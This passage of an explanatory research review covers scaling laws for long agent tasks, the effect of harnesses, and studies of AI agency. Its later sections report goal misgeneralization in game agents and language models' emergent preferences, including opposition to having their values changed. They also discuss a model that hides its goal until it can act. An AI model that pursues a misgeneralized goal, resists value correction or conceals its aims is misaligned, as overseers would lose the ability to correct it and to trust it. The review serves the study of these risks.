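| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 81% |

The failure rate is constant within every task, but the agent gets through 70% of first hours, 76% of the second hours it reaches and 81% of the third, because it tends to fail the hard tasks early. Most of the long tasks it finishes are therefore easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent became more reliable as it worked.

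Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both attempts succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 53%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour attempts both succeed more often than a single two-hour attempt does, whereas a falling rate makes this less likely than success on the two-hour task.

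Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. The older of two datasets suggested a rising rate for the five leading models. The newer one suggested the same for most leading models, but not when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a two-hour task differs from a one-hour task only in length, which METR's data can't confirm. A rising rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or only that long tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests.

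### Mistakes in the agent's own history

A more direct approach is to keep the task the same and vary its length. Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told the models to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

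All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant success rate of about 95% per turn would give that result, but the model's success rate on the first turn was clearly higher. Larger models lasted for more turns, although extra knowledge was no help in the task. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit of size was shrinking, but they tested at most four sizes from any model family and didn't fit a scaling law.

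Sinha and colleagues then investigated why accuracy fell. They replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the way models learn. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of wrong sums with another wrong sum, so better prediction could make an agent less reliable.

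Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. They may also have worked out each turn separately, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the history also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason first.

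Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words that each stood for a number, and looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake every 10,000 steps and Gemini about one every 540. Both would have been right on more than 99.8% of steps, so a test of single steps would hardly have distinguished them.

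If a single mistake ruins a task, self-conditioning does no further harm, because the agent has already failed. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still repair the mistake, and on such tasks the simple formula can greatly underestimate the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so half of its runs last 693 steps instead of 69, with no improvement in its accuracy per step. An agent has far more opportunities to recover when it writes software, because it can run tests after every change, than when it buys non-refundable plane tickets.

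Models get no credit on the adding task for correcting their mistakes, and a short program could do the task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The adding task does show that a model can fail to finish a task even when it can do every step.

### Scaling laws for imitation and world models

One way to train an agent is to have it predict what people do. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, looked for scaling laws in this kind of training. Their data was 8.6 years of screen images and controller inputs from people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a video game in which two teams of four fight each other. They trained transformers on two tasks. In world modelling, the model predicts the next image from earlier images and actions. In behaviour cloning, a form of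 imitation learning, it predicts the player's next action.

Both tasks produced power laws much like those for text. For world modelling, Pearce and colleagues also trained an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the law, and its loss was close to the prediction. But the constants varied a great deal between tasks and designs. The table shows this variation for the rule relating the best model size to compute.

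| Task and design | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| World modelling, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| World modelling, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Behaviour cloning, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Behaviour cloning, one vector per image | 0.66 | 4.6 times |

The value of 0.32 comes from a different fitting method, because those models hadn't trained for long enough to use the preferred one. That method gives the last design an exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.66, so part of the contrast comes from the fitting. Another part arises because training corrects only the model's predictions of actions. When the model reads 540 tokens for each image and 16 for each action, it learns from just 3% of the tokens, so extra data is worth more than extra parameters. A developer who changed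 how the agent reads images would have to fit the law again.

These laws describe loss, and Pearce and colleagues didn't measure how well the models played. To justify using loss as a substitute, they cite another team's results from Atari games and NetHack, where lower loss went with higher scores and the correlation was stronger than −0.94 in every game. But the agents in that study imitated a highly skilled program, while people who play *Bleeding Edge* vary in skill, and a model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. When the model chooses its own actions, a small error can also lead to a situation that few recorded players were in, and loss on recorded play is weak evidence of how the model would recover.

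### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts, so it's closer to what an agent has to do. The reward doesn't usually follow a power law, partly because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

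R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes half of the gain by C_mid, two-thirds by twice C_mid and 91% by ten times C_mid.

The study used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. In the longest run, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. They did the same for a larger model, from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These are good forecasts of expensive runs, but they extend only to two or three times the compute already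 used in the same run.

The ceiling for a given model and set of problems depends on how the model is trained. Calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, as did processing more problems at once. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer who compared them too early would choose the wrong one.

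It can also be hard to tell whether a ceiling exists. Cheng and colleagues point out that the flat part of the S-curve usually appears only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute. They compared the S-curve with a straight line in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. On average, both explained over 99% of the variation in the results used for fitting. Yet the S-curve predicts that progress will level off, while the straight line predicts that it will continue at the same rate, which can't go on indefinitely when the maximum score is 100%.

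Small errors in estimating the ceiling would matter greatly for long tasks. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error at about two percentage points, based on three repeated runs. Suppose a similar forecast put an agent's eventual success rate per step at 97%, plus or minus two points. By the simple formula, half of the agent's attempts would last 14 steps if the true rate were 95%, and 69 steps if it were 99%.

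Khatri and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work. Their model gives one answer to each mathematics problem, and a program can check it. They found that runs with small batches of problems stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on problems held back from training continued to rise.

### What longer runs add

Compute also matters after training, since an agent that works for longer can test and improve its solution. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this extra work helps on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up software and completing formal proofs. The tasks came from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench, and fell into ten categories. The study covered ten model versions, with four or five in each category. At set times, it recorded the best solution an agent had found so far, so scores could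 never fall.

One formula relates running time to the odds of a score, which are the score divided by its distance from 100%. Each doubling of running time multiplies the odds by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.23, a doubling raises a score of 40% to about 45%, but a score of 90% to only about 92%. The starting odds and the factor depend on the model and the category.

Zheng and colleagues predict an agent's starting level and later growth from the model's results on 29 other benchmarks, which they first reduce to five components. The first component is a broad average, and the second contrasts performance as an agent with knowledge and reasoning. The components have different weights in the two predictions. On formal proofs, models that score higher on the second component tend to start higher but improve more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores on these tasks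 and then diverged. An early ranking of agents can therefore differ from the final one, even though all of them follow the same type of curve.

They fitted the curves to scores from the first 60% of each AutoLab run and the first 8 hours of each EdgeBench run, then used them to predict the rest, up to 12 hours on EdgeBench. The curves explained most of the variation in later scores, with an average R² of 0.844 across the ten categories. But scores change slowly by that stage, so simpler methods also predicted them well.

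| Method of predicting later scores | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Assume no further change | 3.10 |
| Fit a separate curve to each model | 2.52 |
| Use five components of the other benchmarks | 2.31 |
| Use the other benchmarks, with the number of components chosen from early scores only | 2.43 to 2.49 |

The last row is the fairest test of the method, because Zheng and colleagues chose five components partly by looking at errors on the later scores. In that row, knowing a model's other abilities improves the forecast very little once its own early progress is known. With only four or five models in a category, many weightings of five components fit equally well, so we can't tell from the study which abilities cause faster growth. The hypothesis that starting well and continuing to improve draw on different abilities is reasonable and has some support. On average, the 29 benchmarks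 correlated at 0.45 with final scores but only 0.19 with how often a model was still improving near the end.

Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 over the recorded period, but fewer models contributed to the later gains. On a given task, an average of 83% of models improved in the first interval and 48% in the last. The share fell in all ten categories, by 20 percentage points for formal proofs and 54 for making computer systems faster. Some models stopped improving because they had made most of their gains early. On the systems tasks, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their recorded gains by 60% of the time limit, while GLM-5.2 had made 72%.

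The fall doesn't necessarily mean that agents run out of ideas. On EdgeBench, the first interval doubles the running time, from 2 hours to 4, while the last increases it by only a fifth, from 10 hours to 12. If progress depends on the proportional increase in time, as it does in the formula, fewer models should improve in the last interval even if the agents haven't changed.

The result can still help decide when to stop a run. Zheng and colleagues devised a rule that stops a run when the expected improvement no longer justifies continuing. In a replay of past runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered the final score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. Outsiders can't yet check the AutoLab figures because the team hasn't released those runs. The study also doesn't measure the returns to larger models or more training, since it varied only how long existing models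 worked.

### A score belongs to the model and its harness

An agent's results depend on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that a model's reported score is really a "model-plus-harness score". Gu divides an agent into six parts: the model that does the reasoning, its memory, the selection of what it reads at each step, the choice of tools and helper agents, the control loop, and the checks on its actions. Training a larger model mainly improves the first part. Gu's division is a way to organise research, and Gu doesn't claim it could be fitted to data as an equation.

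The parts of an agent other than the model can make a large difference. Gu cites SWE-agent, which greatly improved a model's success at fixing software bugs by changing how it used the computer, without changing the model. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from running the same model in two harnesses.

A better harness can change the slope of a scaling law for task length if it helps some models more than others. If it lengthened the tasks every model can finish by the same factor, only the law's level would change. Suppose a small model makes a mistake on 2% of steps and a larger one on 1%, and any mistake they don't catch ends the run. In a harness with no means of checking work, half of the small model's runs last 34 steps and half of the larger model's last 69, so the larger model can do tasks twice as long. Suppose a second harness lets them test their work,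 and the small model catches half of its mistakes while the larger one catches 90%. The lengths become 69 and 693 steps, a tenfold difference, so the second harness would give a much steeper scaling law for the same models.

A harness can also narrow the gap between smaller and larger models, which makes the scaling law flatter. For example, deleting old turns from the history may help a smaller model that repeats its own mistakes but do nothing for a larger model that reasons afresh on each turn.

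Using the same harness for every model makes comparisons easier but not neutral, because a harness may suit the way one model works or compensate for weaknesses that another doesn't have. Porian and colleagues faced a similar problem with training settings, which they tuned separately for each model size. The equivalent for agents would be finding a good harness for each model before fitting the curve, which would require many long and expensive runs.

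A law stated only in model size or training compute therefore applies to a particular harness (the software around the model), or to a particular way of choosing one. It can't predict the gain when developers improve the harness so that an existing model can finish longer tasks.

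## Agency as the pursuit of goals

Two agents that can finish the same long tasks may still aim at different things. Separating three concepts helps describe the difference. Goal-directedness is how consistently a system's behaviour serves some objective. Coherence means that a system's preferences fit together, so that if it picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, it also picks tea over water. The content of a goal is what the system aims at, such as a clean kitchen or a large profit.

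A system can be goal-directed, have coherent preferences or have a specified goal without meeting the other two conditions. Imagine a trading program that works hard to exchange whatever it holds for something it prefers, but prefers gold to silver, silver to copper and copper to gold. Each trade is goal-directed, but the program has no overall goal, and it would pay a fee for every trade even though the trades lead back to the metal it started with. A printed ranking of 500 films is coherent but doesn't do anything. A charity's mission statement specifies a goal but doesn't act or choose.

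### Equal loss, different goals

An agent's training loss can't show which goal it has if several goals lead to the same behaviour in training, just as loss couldn't show which leap-year rule a model had learned. Two policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) that choose the same actions throughout training have the same loss, even if they would act very differently elsewhere, so no scaling law for loss can distinguish them.

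*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent with the wrong goal. It also cites Richens and Everitt's result that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned what causes what there. Their result takes the agent's goal as given, so robust performance is good evidence of what an agent knows, but not of what it would use that knowledge for.

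*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

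"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents that keep their abilities under new conditions but pursue a different goal from the one their training rewarded. In one experiment, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the end still ran to the end when the coin was moved, often missing it. An agent that walked into the first obstacle would miss the coin too, but only because its skill had failed to carry over. To separate the two cases formally, the paper tests whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a rule that involves no goal.

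In another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys became useless, but the agent still routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

### What training favours

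Training can be more likely to produce one goal than another even when both give the same loss. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is simpler for their networks to represent or brings more frequent rewards. In one maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the images or the training method.

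Developers can also make the training less ambiguous. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more often. Across the whole training set, an agent that always ran to the end would still have earned about 98% of the possible reward, so its average score would barely have revealed the wrong goal. Even so, the few exceptions were enough for training to change that goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find it anywhere.

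The training method also affects which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several methods, including one designed to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. Except in one extreme case, all the methods produced agents that performed well on levels where the intended goal and the false one coincide. Only levels where the two goals differed showed which agents had learned the false one. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the altered levels, without any information about rewards there.

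These results show that an agent's goal can be partly predicted, but not from the loss. The researchers also knew in advance which two goals to separate. A developer who hadn't thought of "go to the end" would have had no reason to move the coin.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

Another approach is to measure what a system prefers and plot the result against its capability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, then fitted this formula to the answers:

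P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their average utilities differ by 1, the formula predicts that the model will pick the one with the higher average 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, the prediction is 98%. When the formula fits well, a single ranking can account for the model's choices.

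The fit improved with model capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by MMLU score. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of such sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

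Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, which the team thinks is due to overlapping training data. More capable models were also more opposed to coercive power and to having their own values changed. But other value judgments may not depend on size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relation between size and the models' answers within three families, the largest of which ran from 8 to 235 billion parameters.

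The rise in coherence is a correlation across released models, which differ in data and later training as well as in size, so it isn't a scaling law. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly replicates it with 20 newer models. In choices involving questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weak models, however, strongly favour whichever option is in a particular position, first or second. When their answers are averaged over both orders, these models seem nearly indifferent, and their preferences look circular. Removing them weakened the Quora correlation to −0.60. On a second set, of professional tasks, it left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent rise in coherence may therefore be only a decline in this position bias.

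*Incoherent Values?* (2026) challenges the link between coherence and model size more directly. It varies a statement by degrees and tests whether a model's choices change sensibly. In an invented example, a model that would accept a 10% pay cut for a shorter working week should also accept a 5% cut. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar weaknesses in surveys of models' cultural values and recommended checking how much the results depend on survey design.

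### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. If it predicts text well, it will have learned which outcomes people usually welcome, and its ranking could reflect that knowledge.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models things they had said they preferred. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models and found coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as entries in a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Half of the prompts used an outcome the model had ranked high, and half used one it had ranked low. Three other models judged pairs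 of entries without seeing the prompts.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds something harmful | Mentions no funding | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference, but the models wrote much better when urged to do well, so they were capable of improving and the judges could notice. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the consequences altogether. That comparison used causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, rather than each model's own ranking of outcomes.

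The preferences could still matter despite this result. A conscientious translator would do equally careful work for a charity she admired and one she didn't, and developers train models to be helpful whatever the task. The preferences might still affect a decision between two outcomes, as in the question about the paintings. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds mismatches between models' preferences and their decisions too. It compared models' choices in the last round of economic games, when there are no later rounds to plan for, with predictions based on preferences they had expressed elsewhere. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

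### Using one's abilities for a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured goal-directedness itself, which they define as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities for a goal it has been given. The difficulty is that a model may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't apply itself. Their measure tries to remove the effect of ability:

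goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's abilities would allow 17.5. If it builds a tower of 16.5 centimetres, it has achieved 1.5 of the possible 2.5 centimetres above random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

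Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model's abilities allow by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating a model that did each part just as well during the full task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, so the models could get a better estimate by measuring several times and averaging the results. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them.

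Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests the measure captures a real trait. Goal-directedness wasn't closely related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at moving blocks as instructed, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

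Eight models are too few to plot goal-directedness against scale. All of them date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The measure also covers only goals given in the prompt, so the CoinRun agent could score badly on collecting coins while consistently pursuing the end of the level. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore adds a search for goal-related information inside the network. The agent in that study handled changes that left a task equally difficult well, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could mislead it.

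### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from a model's mistakes. If a powerful AI consistently pursued the wrong goal, its errors should all lean the same way. If it were merely unreliable (a "hot mess"), they should vary from one attempt to the next. The study gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

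error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results vary around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, the study recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model's programs always pass eight tests out of ten. If the same two tests fail every time, the average squared error per test is 0.2, and all of it is bias. If two random tests fail each time, every test has an average result of 0.8, so the bias² is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The total error is still 0.2, but 80% of it is variance.

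Besides programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, science questions, and safety questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

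| What changes | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need longer reasoning or more actions | Rises |
| Longer attempts at the same task | Higher, with similar accuracy |
| Larger models on easy questions | Falls |
| Larger models on the hardest questions | Stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |
| Larger models imitating the step-by-step program | Rises |
| A larger allowance for reasoning | Usually falls slightly |
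| Averaging several answers | Falls |

In the imitation experiment, next-token loss followed a clear power law as the transformers grew. When the transformers generated a sequence of steps on their own, bias shrank much faster with size than variance did, so the larger models' remaining errors came increasingly from inconsistency rather than from aiming at the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

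The critics mostly accept the measurements but reject this conclusion. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. He also objects to measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.03. The large model has an eighth of the error and its results vary less, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The measure also counts a rock as perfectly coherent, because a rock does the same thing every time.

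RobertM adds that bias needn't reflect a wrong goal. The small transformers were aiming for the lowest point but missed it because they couldn't follow the path. The study also provides little evidence about a model that deliberately hides its goal, since such a model might make no unusual errors until it had a chance to act.

The link with the length of reasoning is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that this comparison doesn't settle the cause. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify almost any of them. The question itself would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

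In a reply to RobertM, the team agreed that some of its writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured. This is different from how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble one another. These properties can change differently with scale. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), for example, larger models kept to an assigned character better over a long conversation, though even the largest drifted.

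### How both findings can be right

Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models are more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues report that they sometimes aren't. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the choices a model usually makes, and the second is about how its errors vary between attempts.

Suppose a model ranks several outcomes and, in every pair, picks the higher-ranked one 80% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues would score this model as perfectly coherent, because they check the ranking against the option the model usually picks. The other method gives the opposite result if we treat the higher-ranked option as the correct answer and use the version that compares each answer with the most common one. The most common answer is then always correct, so there is no bias, variance accounts for all of the error, and the model counts as perfectly incoherent.

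The tasks also differ in length. Choosing between two sentences takes a single step, while repairing a program may take dozens, with a chance of losing track of the goal at each one. A model could therefore have very stable preferences and still carry out long tasks erratically.

Neither result shows how dangerous a system would be. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* describes a proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the *Hot Mess* study, that an entity's effective capability is its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grew tenfold while that fraction halved, effective capability would still be five times as large. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly argues that an adult can do far more than a baby despite being less coherent. The baby coordinates its few possible actions quite well toward being fed, while the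 adult has many unrelated projects and wastes a good deal of effort.

### Whether intelligence requires agency

If general problem-solving required the pursuit of goals, measuring goals separately would matter less, because evidence of general problem-solving would also be evidence of goals. According to a common argument for this requirement, a system can solve unfamiliar problems only if it has learned how to learn. To learn well, it must monitor its own thinking and notice when an approach isn't working. Monitoring is useful only if the system then decides what to try next, which is planning, and a system that plans is an agent.

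The first step is nearly true by definition if intelligence means acquiring new skills efficiently, as Chollet proposed, but false if it means doing many things well. Another commenter on RobertM's post describes a system that surpasses most people at most tasks but can't break a new problem down into parts it knows how to solve. Such a system would be very useful even though it hadn't learned how to learn.

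The step from learning to self-monitoring is weaker. If a text contains "cat, tac; dog, god; sun,", a good predictor will continue with "nus". It has learned the rule from two examples without necessarily examining its own thinking. An ideal predictor would start with many possible rules and give more weight to those that had predicted the earlier words, which requires only arithmetic with probabilities. Self-monitoring helps real systems because their computing power is limited, but learning doesn't require it.

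Self-monitoring also doesn't require plans about the world. A simple program that finds the square root of 2 might start with 1.5, square it, compare the result with 2, and, because it is too large, adjust the guess to 1.4167 and then 1.41422. The program tracks its own error to determine whether to continue, but it isn't designed to change anything outside the calculation.

Even a system that plans may have no lasting goal. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but its goal ends with the game, and it does nothing to make sure it plays another. The argument that intelligent systems will pursue goals of their own is incomplete because it doesn't show that planning within a task leads to aims that persist between tasks.

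A very good text predictor is a counterexample to the argument as a whole. It could finish a half-written proof or give the diagnosis an expert would give. It receives text and returns probabilities for the next token, and it would return the same probabilities whether or not anybody acted on them, because it doesn't choose them for their effects. People could use it to solve a wide range of problems even though it pursues no goals.

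The counterexample shows only that such a system is possible. Low loss can't confirm that a real model is like this, because a system that predicted well for some further purpose would have the same loss in training. It's also easy to build an agent out of a predictor. Someone could ask it what a determined project manager would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Together, the predictor and this loop would pursue the project, with the goal coming from the prompt.

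Hägele and colleagues argue that language models aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. They add that, of all the systems whose state changes over time, almost none steadily optimise a fixed objective. RobertM responds in a post by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's objection that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers are trying hard to build models that keep pursuing a goal through long, difficult tasks. More capable models may therefore become more goal-directed because customers want work finished, even if intelligence doesn't require it.

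## How far the trends can be extrapolated

The evidence on scale, capability and agency comes from existing models, so predicting what a future model will do means extending a curve past its last data point. This is reliable only if the causes of the trend keep working in the same way and the measure still separates better systems from worse ones. The forecaster also needs to know what score on that measure corresponds to the capability being forecast.

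A child's height shows how each condition can fail. A girl who is 138 centimetres tall at age 10, and has grown 6 centimetres a year since age 5, would be 2.58 metres tall at 30 at that rate, but the causes of her growth stop working in her teens. If her parents mark her height on a wall chart that ends at 150 centimetres, the marks will stop rising while she is still growing. Even a perfect forecast of her height wouldn't show whether she will be good at basketball.

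A scaling law for loss meets some of these conditions. Researchers hold the training method constant, so the causes stay the same as long as developers keep using that method. Loss also continues to distinguish better models from worse ones until it gets close to the irreducible loss. But nobody knows what loss general intelligence would require, and attempts to estimate it, such as the Direct Approach, have produced very wide ranges. A historical trend in benchmark scores measures something closer to what people care about, but its causes change from year to year, and benchmarks stop distinguishing models once scores approach the maximum.

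### Compute and capability at the frontier

For years, each generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the AI news site Transformer. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

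| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 150 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute, but the next step added slightly more to the index with less compute because OpenAI had found a better way to use it. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.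 The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

The scaling law for pretraining may well have held throughout. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the curve predicted. So a forecaster could have predicted GPT-4.5's performance correctly and still have missed what the best model could do six months later, because developers had moved away from scaling pretraining.

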